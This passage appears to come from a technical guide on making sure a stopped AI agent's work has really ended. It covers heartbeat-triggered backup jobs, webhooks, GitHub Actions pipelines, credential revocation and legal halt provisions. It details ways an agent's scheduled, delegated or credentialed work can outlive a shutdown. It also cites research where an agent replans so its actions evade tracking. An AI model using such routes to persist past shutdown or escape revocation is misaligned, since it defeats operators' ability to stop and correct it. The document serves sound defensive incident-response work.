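Suppose the agent in the retraining example sends a signal every minute, and a program on the office server starts a backup training job after five minutes without one. The last signal arrives at 13:59:40, and the engineer stops the agent at 14:00. The stop causes the program to start the backup job at 14:04:40, so a reviewer who checked at 14:02 would not have found it. Freezing the agent's process instead of ending it would have had the same result, because a frozen process sends no signals either.

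After the stop, the reviewer has less than five minutes to discover the arrangement, find the program and change its settings, so Lu would disable the task before stopping the agent. If the agent's signal keeps a necessary service running, Lu recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.

Disabling a dependent task is useful only if it happens before the agent is stopped, which conflicts with the wish to stop a dangerous agent at once. Lu would not let checks on what is still running delay an urgent stop. To keep the delay short, the environment can record everything an agent starts, delegates or schedules, in a place the agent cannot change. A shutdown program can then disable the dependent tasks within moments and stop the agent immediately afterwards. If the record has gaps, the operator may have to shut down more than the agent's own work, and may interrupt unrelated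 tasks.

Without such a record, no single command lists these arrangements. The waiting program appears in the process list, but it looks like ordinary monitoring, and the task it would start does not exist yet. The harness's command log may show the agent setting it up, and regular outgoing messages from the agent are another clue. On Linux, the reviewer should also check systemd's `OnFailure=` setting, which can start another service when one fails. If the harness runs as a service with that setting, a forced kill can start the second service, but an ordinary `systemctl stop` normally won't if the harness shuts down cleanly.

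## Webhooks and CI pipelines

Some leftover work is triggered by an event rather than scheduled for a set time. In the retraining example, the agent set up the storage service to send a message when the training data next changes. The agent also caused a build, which started at 13:58 in response to the release tag and is still running when the engineer presses Stop. Both the message and the build can proceed without the agent.

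### How a webhook outlives the program that registered it

A webhook involves up to three programs. One registers the webhook, a service stores the registration and sends the messages, and a third program receives them. The registration is mainly a web address and a list of events. According to *About webhooks*, documentation from the code-hosting service GitHub, a subscriber creates the webhook once, and GitHub then sends an HTTP request to the address whenever a listed event occurs.

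In the retraining example, the storage service saved the registration in the company's account, so the webhook can still start the evaluation at 15:30, an hour and a half after the harness exited.

A callback may instead go to the agent itself, for example when a payment goes through. After the agent stops, normally nothing is listening at that address, so the delivery fails. The failure is harmless, but the registration remains, so the next event triggers another attempt. If a service manager restarts the harness, the new process receives the callback and may resume the work.

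Another program may also have taken over the agent's callback address. Developers sometimes use a tunnelling tool such as ngrok, which Stripe suggests for testing, to give a program on their own machine a temporary public address. Any program that uses that address later can receive callbacks meant for the agent.

Checking that a webhook message is authentic does not show that the event it reports is recent. Stripe signs each message with a timestamp, and its libraries by default accept timestamps within five minutes of the current time. But Stripe generates a new signature and timestamp for every delivery attempt, so a retry of a two-day-old event still passes. The receiver needs a fence to keep out events from a stopped run.

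When a webhook's address belongs to a third service, stopping the agent does not make the delivery fail. GitHub gives examples of what the receiver can do with a delivery, including starting tests on another company's server and deploying code to production. The receiver runs these jobs under its own account, so to stop them the reviewer has to disable the webhook's registration at the sender or change how the receiver handles the message.

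Disabling the webhook registration can come too late to stop work triggered by events already sent. Stripe tells developers to confirm receipt before starting any lengthy work, and to put incoming events in a queue. Stripe can therefore list an event as "Delivered" while the work it will start is still waiting in the receiver's queue.

### How long deliveries can recur

GitHub and Stripe treat a failed delivery very differently.

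| | GitHub | Stripe |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retries | None | For up to three days, at growing intervals; in a test sandbox, three times over a few hours |
| Resending by hand | For three days | For 15 days from the dashboard, or 30 days from the command line |
| Effect of disabling the webhook | Deliveries stop until somebody reactivates it | If a retry comes due while the webhook is off, Stripe makes no further retries of that event |

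If a callback from Stripe fails on Monday afternoon, Stripe can still deliver the same event on Thursday morning. By then the receiving server may be working again, and the people who stopped the agent may have moved on to other work.

GitHub doesn't automatically retry failed webhook deliveries, but a company can add its own retries. GitHub's *Handling failed webhook deliveries* suggests a script that runs on a schedule and resends whatever failed. A reviewer should check for such a script before assuming that a failed delivery won't be resent. GitHub also records a failure if the receiver takes longer than 10 seconds to respond, so a "failed" delivery may have started work that a second delivery would repeat.

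Briefly disabling a Stripe webhook does not cancel its pending retries. If a reviewer disables the webhook at 15:00 and a colleague enables it again at 15:30, a retry due at 16:00 still goes out. Resending an event by hand doesn't cancel its automatic retries either, even if the receiver accepts the resent event, so the receiver may get it again.

If a reviewer redirects a webhook to a harmless address, retries for earlier events may still go to the old one. Shopify, an online-shop platform, retries a failed delivery eight times over four hours and sends each retry to the address configured when the event occurred, according to its *Updates to webhook retry mechanism*.

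On GitHub, a reviewer should usually deactivate a suspicious webhook before deciding whether to delete it. GitHub's *Disabling webhooks* explains that a webhook can be reactivated after it is deactivated but not restored after it is deleted. Deactivating a repository's webhook requires administrator rights, and only an organisation owner can deactivate an organisation-wide one.

### Continuous integration

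*Continuous integration* (CI) is the practice of combining programmers' changes frequently and testing each change automatically. A team keeps its code in a *repository*, which stores the files and their history. When somebody uploads (*pushes*) a change to the repository, a CI service copies the code to a machine, builds the program and runs the tests. Many teams also let the service *deploy* the new version, or put it into use. The whole sequence is called a *pipeline*.

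GitHub's CI service is GitHub Actions. A *workflow* is a file in the repository that lists events and the *jobs* to run when one of them occurs. Each job consists of *steps* and runs on a *runner*, a machine that GitHub or the company provides. A *workflow run* is one execution of a workflow and is separate from the agent's run.

### One release tag from push to deployment

The release tag in the retraining example might pass through GitHub Actions as follows.

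| Time | What happens | What can still prevent the release |
|---|---|---|
| 13:58:00 | The agent pushes the tag `v1.4`, which creates a push event | A rule that bars the agent's account from starting workflows |
| 13:58:05 | GitHub finds a workflow for tags that begin with `v1.` and queues a workflow run | Cancelling the workflow run |
| 13:59 | A runner takes the build job, and GitHub issues a token for it | Cancelling the workflow run |
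| 14:00 | The engineer stops the agent | Cancelling the workflow run |
| 14:07 | The build succeeds, and the deployment job starts with the company's publishing password | Cancelling the workflow run |
| 14:10 | The deployment job publishes the new version | Nothing; somebody has to withdraw the version |

The agent only pushed the tag. Deleting the tag at 14:01 would be a poor substitute for cancelling the workflow run, and it could start another run, because GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists tag deletion as an event. According to the same page, GitHub creates no events for tags when someone pushes more than three at once, so a tag in the repository is not proof that a workflow ran.

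The workflow run can also take far longer than 12 minutes. GitHub lets a job run for up to six hours on GitHub's runners and up to five days on a company's own runner. If the company's runner is off, the job can wait in the queue for 24 hours before GitHub cancels it. If an engineer switches the runner off at 14:00 and back on at 09:00 the next day, a release job queued in the meantime will still run, and the release will go out late.

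### Whose permissions the pipeline uses

The workflow run uses its own credentials, not the agent's login. At the start of each job, GitHub creates a token called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which belongs to an app that GitHub installs on the repository. The token is limited to the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job ends. For outside services, the job uses *secrets*, which are passwords and keys that somebody has stored in GitHub's settings and that the agent may never have seen.

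Disabling the agent's account at 14:01 or revoking its token might not stop the release, because the build job already has its own token and the deployment job will get a new one at 14:07.

According to GitHub's *Re-run workflows and jobs*, anyone with write permission can re-run a workflow for 30 days. The re-run uses the same version of the code and the privileges of the account that triggered the original, not those of the person who re-runs it. A colleague who re-runs the cancelled release could publish what the engineer meant to stop.

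Some agents run inside a workflow. *GitHub removes PAT requirement for agentic workflows*, a trade-press article from June 2026, reports that these agents can now use the built-in token instead of a personal access token (PAT), which is tied to one person's account. When an agent uses the built-in token, there is no personal account to disable, and the way to stop the agent is to cancel its workflow run.

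### Workflow runs that wait for a person

A team can require approval before a deployment by defining an *environment*, a named target such as "production" with its own rules and secrets. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a list of up to six reviewers, one of whom must approve. Another setting prevents whoever started the deployment from approving it, and a team should turn this on if an agent's account is on the list. According to GitHub's *Using environments for deployment*, the job cannot read the environment's secrets until a reviewer approves, but administrators can bypass the rules by default.

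On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories, so the small company in the example may not have this protection for its private code.

A deployment can wait up to 30 days for approval, during which it uses no processor time and appears on no runner. Cancelling the workflow run is safer than leaving the deployment waiting, which relies on every colleague knowing not to approve it.

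GitHub has several other holds, and each covers a particular case:

- *GitHub's own coding agent:* workflows triggered by a push from Copilot wait for a person to approve them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove this safeguard in return for faster test results.
- *Suspicious workflow runs:* since July, GitHub (2026) has held workflow runs that look malicious until somebody with write access approves them in a logged-in browser session. This applies only to public repositories.
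- *Packages on npm:* in May, GitHub introduced an optional stage at npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, where a new package waits for a further approval after the pipeline has submitted it.

None of these would necessarily have held the tag in the example, which an agent with ordinary write access pushed to a private repository. GitHub (2026) announced a more general control in June, now in public preview, that lets administrators list the accounts and events that may start workflows. By default, everyone with write access can start them. The new rules let a company allow an agent to push code without letting it start a pipeline. However, GitHub checks the rules before a workflow runs, so adding a rule at 14:01 would not cancel a release that began at 13:58.

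### Schedules, dispatches and automatic merges

A scheduled workflow can also start long after the agent's last push because, like the timers outside CI, it doesn't depend on the program that created it. GitHub runs it from the repository's *default branch*, the main line of development, as often as every five minutes. Heavy load can delay the start, so a reviewer who checks just after the scheduled time may look too early. In public repositories, GitHub disables scheduled workflows after 60 days without activity.

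Removing the agent from the company's GitHub organisation does not stop its scheduled workflows. GitHub associates each scheduled workflow with an account, and the workflow can keep running while that account is active, even if the account no longer belongs to the organisation. Suspending the agent's account may not stop the workflow either, because the associated account can change, for example to that of a person who changes the default branch. The reviewer should therefore disable the workflow itself. GitHub will reactivate it if somebody with write permission later changes the schedule in the file.

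In a *manual dispatch*, a person or program starts a chosen workflow through GitHub's website, command-line tool or API. In a *remote dispatch*, an outside program sends GitHub a named event, which starts every workflow that accepts that name. If the agent left a script on the office server that sends such an event once the cleaned data is ready, the pipeline starts at 15:30 even though GitHub had no record of the plan at 14:00. The reviewer would find the script on the server.

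With *automatic merging*, an agent's decision to merge can take effect after the agent has stopped. A *pull request* proposes to merge a set of changes into another branch. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* explains that anyone with write permission can ask GitHub to merge it as soon as the required reviews and tests have passed. If the agent does this at 13:50 and a colleague approves the changes at 17:00, GitHub then merges them, which can start a deployment. The colleague may have meant only that the code looked correct. The pull request's author and anyone with write permission can turn automatic merging off.

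### Workflows that start other workflows

To prevent endless loops, GitHub does not start further workflows in response to most actions that a workflow performs with its built-in token. Both kinds of dispatch are exceptions. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) describes a partial exception for pull requests, added in June 2026. The restriction applies only to the built-in token. In an example from GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, a workflow uses a stored personal token to add a label, which starts every workflow that responds to labels.

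| What a workflow does | With the built-in token | With a stored personal token |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes code | Starts nothing | Starts workflows that respond to pushes |
| Opens or updates a pull request | Creates workflow runs that wait for approval | Starts workflows that respond to pull requests |
| Sends a manual or remote dispatch | Starts the workflow | Starts the workflow |

A workflow can also be set to run after another one, whichever token the first one used. GitHub starts the second workflow when the first completes, whatever the result, unless the second workflow's own conditions check for success. Cancelling the first run can therefore start the second, much as cancelling a Slurm job can release a job that depends on it. The second workflow may also have secrets and write permissions that the first lacked. GitHub limits such a chain to three levels after the first workflow,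 so in a sequence from A to F, E and F never start.

### What cancelling a workflow does

Cancelling is a negotiation between GitHub's server and the conditions in the workflow file. GitHub's *Workflow cancellation reference* sets out the sequence:

1. The server checks the condition of every running job again. A job with the condition `always()` continues. A job without a condition does not, because the default requires earlier work to have succeeded.
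2. The server tells the runners which jobs to cancel.
3. In the jobs that continue, the server checks the conditions of the unfinished steps in the same way.
4. For each step that has to end, the runner sends SIGINT to the step's main process. After 7.5 seconds it sends SIGTERM, and after another 2.5 seconds it kills the process tree.
5. After five minutes, the server forcibly ends any job or step that it has marked for cancellation and that is still running.

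The five-minute limit does not apply to a job whose condition keeps it running, because the server never marked that job for cancellation. A reviewer who sees activity ten minutes after cancelling should read the workflow file before concluding that the cancellation failed.

Developers often use such conditions for cleanup, for instance to delete a rented test server whether or not the tests passed. They can also set a step to run only after a cancellation. *Cancel Runs on Workflow Cancellation*, from Currents, a company that displays test results, recommends using such a step to notify Currents of the cancellation. Without it, Currents can show the tests as in progress for up to an hour after they have stopped. The usual mistake is the opposite, where work that is still running appears to have finished.

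The same conditions can keep a harmful step running. If a developer put `always()` on the job that publishes the release, an ordinary cancellation at 14:08 would not stop that job.

*Force-cancel*, which is available through the API, ignores conditions such as `always()`. GitHub (2023) introduced it for workflow runs that had stopped responding to cancellation requests, and advises using it only after an ordinary cancellation has failed. That advice is sensible for routine work, because force-cancel also skips the clean-up and may leave a rented server running. But if an `always()` step is about to publish something the company doesn't want published, waiting for the ordinary cancellation to fail may take too long. The reviewer should then force the cancellation and do the clean-up by hand.

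Both kinds of cancellation act on the workflow run and its runners. If a cloud provider has already accepted the deployment job's request to replace the live version, the provider continues the replacement. A cancelled deployment may also have updated three of five servers, so the reviewer has to check which version each one is running.

### Which records to compare

The reviewer should copy the delivery logs first, because they expire soonest. According to GitHub's *Redelivering webhooks*, only deliveries from the past three days are accessible. If the engineer stops the agent at 14:00 on Friday and the reviewer starts at 15:00 on Monday, every delivery from before the stop has disappeared from the list.

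| Record | What to look for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Webhook registrations | Webhooks created or changed during the agent's run, and unfamiliar addresses | Webhooks registered for the organisation or an app instead of the repository |
| Delivery logs | Messages sent after the stop; at Stripe, also the time of the next retry | Deliveries older than three days at GitHub, and what the receiver did |
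| Workflow runs | Queued, running and waiting workflow runs, and those that started after the stop | Schedules, dispatches and merges that have not happened yet |
| Deployments | New versions in each environment | Deployments by jobs that name no environment, or by outside services |
| Changes to workflow files | New events, schedules, conditions and stored tokens | Scripts elsewhere that the workflow runs |
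| Open pull requests | Automatic merging that is still on | Changes that GitHub has already merged |

The comparison should also include workflow files on unmerged branches. Schedules and dispatches need the workflow file to be on the default branch, but a push can start a workflow from the branch that received it. An agent can therefore add a workflow file to its own branch and run it without a merge.

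Filtering workflow runs by the agent's account is unreliable because GitHub attributes a push made with a *deploy key*, an SSH key attached to the repository, to the administrator who approved the key. The reviewer should also search by time and commit, and ask the administrator about any push that also appears in the harness's log.

In the retraining example, the push at 13:58 should have led to one workflow run and one deployment at 14:10. If the deployments page shows another deployment at 14:25, someone may have rerun the workflow, or a second workflow may have followed the first. To check the evaluation, the reviewer compares the storage service's delivery at 15:30 with the log of the company program that received it. If the delivery succeeded but the log shows no evaluation, the reviewer should look in that program's queue.

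## What revoking credentials stops and what it leaves

A provider normally carries out a request only if it comes with a valid *credential*, such as a password, key or token. *Revocation* withdraws a credential or its permissions so that the provider refuses later uses. It can block a program that nobody has found yet, so people often recommend it as the first step after an incident. But revocation does not affect work that no longer needs the credential.

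### Tokens, keys and service accounts

An *access token* is a string that a program sends with each request to show that it may act for an account. Most access tokens expire within hours. OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing them, also has *refresh tokens*, which last longer and let a program get new access tokens. According to Google Cloud, its command-line tool receives both kinds when a user logs in and can keep requesting new access tokens until the refresh token expires.

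An *API key* is a string that a program sends with its requests, and it usually works until somebody deletes it. A *service account* is an account for a program instead of a person. The program can log in with a private key file and use it to request a new access token whenever the old one expires.

When a request arrives, the provider checks that the credential is genuine, has not expired and permits the requested action. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two ways to do this. A token can be a reference that the service looks up each time with the *authorisation server*, the program that issued it, so revocation takes effect at the next lookup. A token can also be *self-contained*, meaning the service reads the permissions and expiry time from the token itself. Such a service may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, because it does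 not check with the authorisation server.

### Later requests and earlier approvals

Suppose the agent in the retraining example has its own service account, which the data-cleaning program and the nightly retraining also use. At 14:01 the engineer blocks this account completely.

| What remains | Permission it needs next | What happens after the block |
|---|---|---|
| Local test program | None from a provider | Overwrites the results file at about 14:20 |
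| Data-cleaning program | The agent's, to upload the data | Runs until about 15:30, then fails to upload |
| Cluster job | The cluster's own accounts | Continues |
| Rented server | None; the provider has accepted the order | Is ready, and costs money, from about 14:05 |
| Queue message | The worker's | The worker deletes the previous model's files |
| Nightly timer | The agent's, to fetch the new data | Starts the retraining at 02:00, which then fails |
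| Webhook | The storage service's stored registration | Starts an evaluation at the next change to the data |
| Release tag | The pipeline's own token and secrets | The pipeline publishes the new version at about 14:10 |

The block makes two of the eight items fail, each when it next uses the account. Because the upload fails, the webhook has no new data to report at 15:30. The provider checked the agent's permission when it accepted the server order and does not need to check it again.

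An open connection can outlast its credential in the same way. AWS's *IAM database authentication* describes login tokens for databases on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. A token is valid for 15 minutes, but the database uses it only for the login, so a program that logged in at 13:55 could still be deleting records at 15:00. To stop it, the reviewer has to end the session in the database.

### Revoking an OAuth token

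Under the OAuth revocation standard, a program revokes a token by sending it to the authorisation server. Servers must support this for refresh tokens and are advised to support it for access tokens. It is better to revoke the refresh token, because a server that supports revoking both should then also invalidate the access tokens based on the same permission. If the reviewer revokes only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the program can use it to get another access token.

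A successful reply to a revocation request is weak evidence that the token no longer works. The server returns status code 200 both for a token it has just revoked and for one that was never valid, so a reviewer who pastes an incomplete token gets no warning. The revocation may also reach some of the provider's servers later than others.

The standard lets a program revoke only its own tokens. Once the harness is gone, a reviewer who lacks its login details needs to revoke its tokens another way, such as through the provider's administration page.

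### Credentials made from other credentials

Programs often exchange one credential for another, such as a broad token for a narrower one that works with a single service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies that the exchange creates no tight link between the two, so revoking the original doesn't necessarily revoke the new token. Some products add this link. The platform described in Thales' *OAuth Token Exchange* records which token came from which, so that revoking the first token in a chain revokes all the others.

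On Google Cloud, deleting a service account's key doesn't revoke the tokens already issued with it, and nobody can revoke those tokens individually. According to Google Cloud, they last up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the company has extended the limit. If an engineer deletes the key at 14:01, a token issued at 13:59 may work until 14:59. To block it sooner, an administrator has to disable or delete the account, or apply a *deny policy*, a rule that refuses the account's requests even if the token is valid. Disabling the account doesn't make the token expire, so Google advises waiting out the token's lifetime before re-enabling the account.

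AWS also issues temporary credentials. Many belong to a *role*, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited session. According to AWS, these sessions last one hour by default and can last up to 12. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS checks permissions at every request, so a deny policy also blocks credentials issued before the policy was added. The policy may take a few minutes to take effect.

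AWS has a button that revokes all of a role's active sessions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* states that the button blocks sessions started before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. A harness still running could start a new session a minute later and continue working, unless the reviewer also removes its permission to use the role.

An agent with enough permissions can also create new long-lived credentials. Google recommends searching the logs for service account keys, user accounts and SSH keys that appeared during the incident, since these can keep working after the original credential is revoked.

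### Cached permissions and slow deletions

To save time, a service may keep a copy of an earlier permission decision. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this with eight *tool gateways*, programs that decide whether to pass an agent's calls on to its tools. Two receivers collected revocation notices, and each forwarded them to four gateways.

The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its four gateways. The receiver confirmed the notice and saved it to disk, but the gateways never received it. The researchers had assigned 112 of the 225 test calls to those gateways, which let all of them through, and every one changed a file or database. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and in 30 more on a second set of machines. Because the researchers set the number of calls, the figure does not measure how often such faults occur, but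 the test shows that a provider can truthfully confirm a revocation while half of its gateways are still open.

In another test, in which an agent chose its own calls, the gateways refused all 31 later calls when the revocation notice reached every gateway. When the notice did not reach them all, they allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes. Liu and colleagues consider a revocation complete only when every gateway confirms that it is enforcing the block and a separate check finds no further changes to the files and databases during a set period.

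Deleting an API key can be slow to take effect too. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon reports ten trials by the security company Aikido in which Google accepted deleted keys for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, so a single refused request does not prove that a key has stopped working. Deleted service account keys stopped working within about five seconds. Google declined to treat the delay as a security issue, and Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect.

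### Okta's kill switch for AI agents

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, offers a "kill switch" for AI agents. According to Okta, the switch consists of three manual steps, in which an administrator disables the agent's record, its linked application, and the authorisation server. The agent then can't obtain new tokens.

Tokens the agent already has remain valid until they expire, unless an administrator revokes them too. If an administrator completes the three steps at 14:05 and the agent has a token that expires at 14:50, the agent could keep using it for another 45 minutes.

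The switch does not activate automatically in response to a policy violation or unusual behaviour, so Okta tells customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for their staff. Okta's undated support page lists automatic triggers as planned but not yet available.

### Should a reviewer revoke everything first?

Revoking credentials first makes the most sense when the agent is still active or somebody has stolen them. Delay allows new requests, and a reviewer can't finish a list of the agent's operations while the agent keeps adding to it.

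However, the agent's account may be the only one that can see or cancel some of its operations, such as tasks on an A2A server. If the reviewer planned to use the agent's login, revoking it locks the reviewer out while those operations keep running. Revocation can also break the agent's own clean-up, such as a script that deletes a rented server when the work is done. And if the agent uses the credential to send a regular signal, revoking it stops the signal, which can start the backup task that Lu recommends disabling first.

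According to AWS's *Revoke user access*, an administrator who disables a user before ending the user's session can no longer end that session from the administration page. The administrator then has to re-enable the user, end the session and disable the user again.

Setting up a separate *responder identity* before any incident avoids most of this conflict. This account can list and cancel operations, read logs and block the agent's account, but it does not need permission to start new work. On Google Cloud, blocking an account with a deny policy, disabling it, deleting its keys and reading the logs require different roles, which somebody has to assign in advance. On AWS, the responder needs permission to change the policies on the agent's role but must not log in through that role, because revoking its sessions would lock out the responder too.

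With such an identity, the reviewer can revoke early without losing control of accepted work:

1. Save the harness's log and any operation identifiers, if this takes only moments.
2. Block the agent's account and its ways of obtaining new tokens, but do not delete the account.
3. Use the responder identity to list and cancel accepted operations.
4. Keep the block in place until the last token has expired, then list the operations again. For role sessions, AWS recommends at least 12 hours.
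5. Remove the account, its keys and its remaining permissions.

The last step matters because revoking an agent's identity may not remove its registration or its trusted status with other systems, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns.

Without a responder identity, the reviewer has to choose whether to revoke the login at once or first use it to cancel the remaining operations. If the agent is still doing damage, it is better to revoke at once and ask the provider to cancel what remains. If the agent has stopped and only known operations are left, the reviewer should cancel them before revoking the login.

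### Credentials that several agents share

If three agents use one API key, revoking it stops all three. AWS warns that revoking a shared role's sessions can cause other users to lose unsaved work.

AWS can instead block a single session if something distinguishes it from the others. The most reliable marker is the *source identity*, a label that a program can set when it starts a session. Nobody can change the label afterwards, and it stays attached if the session takes on another role, which can change the session's name. If nobody set the label before the incident, the reviewer can't use it.

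*VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single act of delegation, so that an agent with valid permission from another source can continue. But Zhu and Wang point out that a shared worker left active might finish the stopped run's work under another run's permission, so they require a new authorisation decision for anything that continues.

Sharing credentials also makes it hard to establish who did what. Jones and colleagues distinguish *delegation*, where the agent keeps its own identity while acting for a user, from *impersonation*, where the service cannot tell the agent from the user. The service's log may then attribute the agent's actions to the user.

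Revocation can make the records even less clear. Leon found that Google groups requests from all deleted API keys under the label "UNKNOWN". A refused request in that group might come from the stopped agent or from an unrelated program using an old key. Giving each agent its own account and each run its own session label avoids most of these problems but creates more accounts to manage.

### *Lingering Authority* and calls already in flight

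*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works, of which only 72 deal with what an agent is authorised to do. The surveyed works include ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them while the agent is working. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests a way to revoke them, PORTICO, which gives a coding agent access to a file for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends.

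For example, an agent changing a timeout setting may need to edit a second file. PORTICO checks the request against prewritten rules and issues a *handle*, a temporary reference that works only for that file and that kind of access. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. It relies on the test result itself, so model output stating that the access is still needed does not keep the handle active.

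PORTICO permits a call only if the agent had that permission from the start or has a valid handle for it. It removes expired permissions before checking the agent's next call, so it refuses a call that uses an expired handle before the call has any effect.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to use the old access, PORTICO blocked it every time and the other version always allowed it. These small, constructed tests confirm that the mechanism works, but do not measure how often agents misuse old permissions. In a broader set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO's stricter control, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions.

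The guarantee does not fully cover calls already in progress. The tested system handled one request at a time. In a system that handles several at once, a call can pass the check just before its permission ends and take effect just afterwards. Santos-Grueiro states that such a system must either put the two events in a fixed order or check the handle again immediately before the effect. Otherwise revocation stops only new approvals. The guarantee also excludes actions that do not pass through PORTICO, such as those of a background program that an approved command left running.

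*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a follow-up, moves the check to the commit point. The service that makes the change verifies the approval in the same indivisible operation, which closes the gap SoundGate leaves between releasing an action and the tool carrying it out. In one test, agents tried to publish code after somebody had withdrawn the approval. A service that checked only whether the code had changed published it in all 12 cases, while one that checked the approval at the commit point published it in none. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

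Even a check at the commit point cannot recall information the agent has already sent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking access to a data source can block future reads but not retrieve what a recipient already has. If the agent emailed a customer list at 13:50, the recipient still has it after every credential has stopped working.

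## What it means for everything to have stopped

If a reviewer revokes an agent's credentials and reports that the agent has "stopped", one colleague may take this to mean that its process has ended, and another that the company is back where it was before the run. Most reviews aim for a state between these two, called *quiescence*, in which a stopped run can cause no further side effects.

### Four meanings of "stopped"

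The meanings differ in practice when two tasks share a program. Suppose the queue worker in the retraining example also serves a colleague's agent, which is preparing a sales forecast. At 14:00 the engineer stops the retraining run and wants the forecast to continue. The worker has not yet reached the message to delete the previous model's files.

| Meaning of "stopped" | What has to be true | What it means for the shared worker |
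|---|---|---|
| The process has ended | The harness is no longer running | The worker carries on and deletes the files when it reaches the message |
| All computation has ended | No program is working for the run | Somebody has to shut the worker down, which interrupts the forecast; the message stays in the queue |
| The run's permission to act has ended | Every service refuses further actions for the run | The worker continues with the forecast, but the storage service refuses the deletion |
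| Somebody has undone the effects | Every change is reversed or offset | Somebody has to restore any files that the worker has already deleted |

Some official guidance focuses on processes. A technical standard for government bodies from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes decommissioning an agent as shutting down its processes, decommissioning its data or memory, and removing or repurposing the tools, logs and resources that only it uses. This description does not mention delegated work or messages already sent, and removing the logs too early would make both harder to find.

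Ending all computation stops the forecast, which nobody wanted to stop, and the worker may still delete the files after a restart. Zhu and Wang point out that even when every process is idle, a timer, a stored credential or a prepared operation at a provider can still lead to a side effect.

When two tasks share a program, ending the permission is the best option because it can stop one task's work while the program keeps running for the other. This works only if each request identifies the task it belongs to. The worker in the retraining example logs in under its own account, so the storage service would need another way to distinguish deletions for the retraining run from deletions for the forecast.

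*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal version of this. Before dealing with an agent, the other party's software checks the agent's credential and rejects it if it has expired or if the software has been notified that the owner revoked it. The agent may keep running, but it cannot complete a covered transaction once notice of the revocation has reached that software. The document revoking the agent's authority, not the technical stop, determines the legal position of what the agent did before and anything it tries afterwards.

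"The permission has ended" can itself describe several conditions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, distinguishes three:

- *No new use:* the provider will not authorise any further request.
- *No unwanted effect:* requests that the provider authorised earlier can no longer do anything the application would reject.
- *Quiescence:* requests that the provider authorised earlier can no longer have any effect at all.

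Suppose a company approves one version of some code, and an agent asks GitHub to merge it. If the request names the approved version, GitHub refuses to merge any other. A reviewer who still wants the change can leave that request pending, because it can have no unwanted effect even though it is not quiescent. The GitHub MCP tool that Santos-Grueiro tested had no way to name the approved version, and a controlled run confirmed that it could merge a version pushed after the approval.

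Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The shares remain sold after the agent is stopped, and reversing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. In another scenario, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants are still down after the agent is stopped, and their output takes days to return.

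Undoing the effects also requires a full list of them, which an agent can make harder to compile. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes an agent that reacts to a timeout by planning again. It may change the order, split it in two or use a different tool, so the new attempt no longer carries the original identifier. If the original purchase and the new attempt both went through, a search for that identifier finds only the original. Reversing a change to shared work can also cause further damage, for example if the forecast already uses the data that the retraining run cleaned.

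### What laws mean by a halt

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and company frameworks, from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

The best-known requirement, in Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, is that the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The company that supplies the system must build this function, and the organisation that uses the system must ensure that oversight happens. Article 14 does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what happens if the halt fails or comes too late. Other articles let public authorities restrict or recall a system,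 but none lets them use the stop function.

The Act also does not settle what counts as a safe state. In a chemical plant, engineers define it in advance, because cutting the power mid-reaction can cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent. Sensors and valves then bring the plant to that state in a fixed order, often automatically if the power or a signal fails. Machinery standards likewise distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop followed by a power cut.

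The safe state for an agent's task also has to be decided in advance. If the retraining run stops after the worker has deleted the old model's files but before the new model is ready, the company has no working model. The run may be quiescent, because nothing more will happen, but customer messages go unsorted. A safe state for this task might require keeping the old model in place until its replacement works, and somebody has to build that rule into the task before the stop.

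Other countries' laws, and two American bills that have not become law, differ in what they would halt.

| Provision | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Korea: Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | In force; the article dates from 2020 | Heads of central government agencies may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam: Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | In force since March 2026 | After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities may require suspension or recall |
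| China: Provisional Measures on human-like interactive AI | In force since July 2026 | A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records |
| United States: AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026; not enacted | Large developers would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off access, suspend one pattern of use, or shut the system down |
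| California: S.B. 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers would have needed the ability to shut down a model, its training and the derivatives they control |

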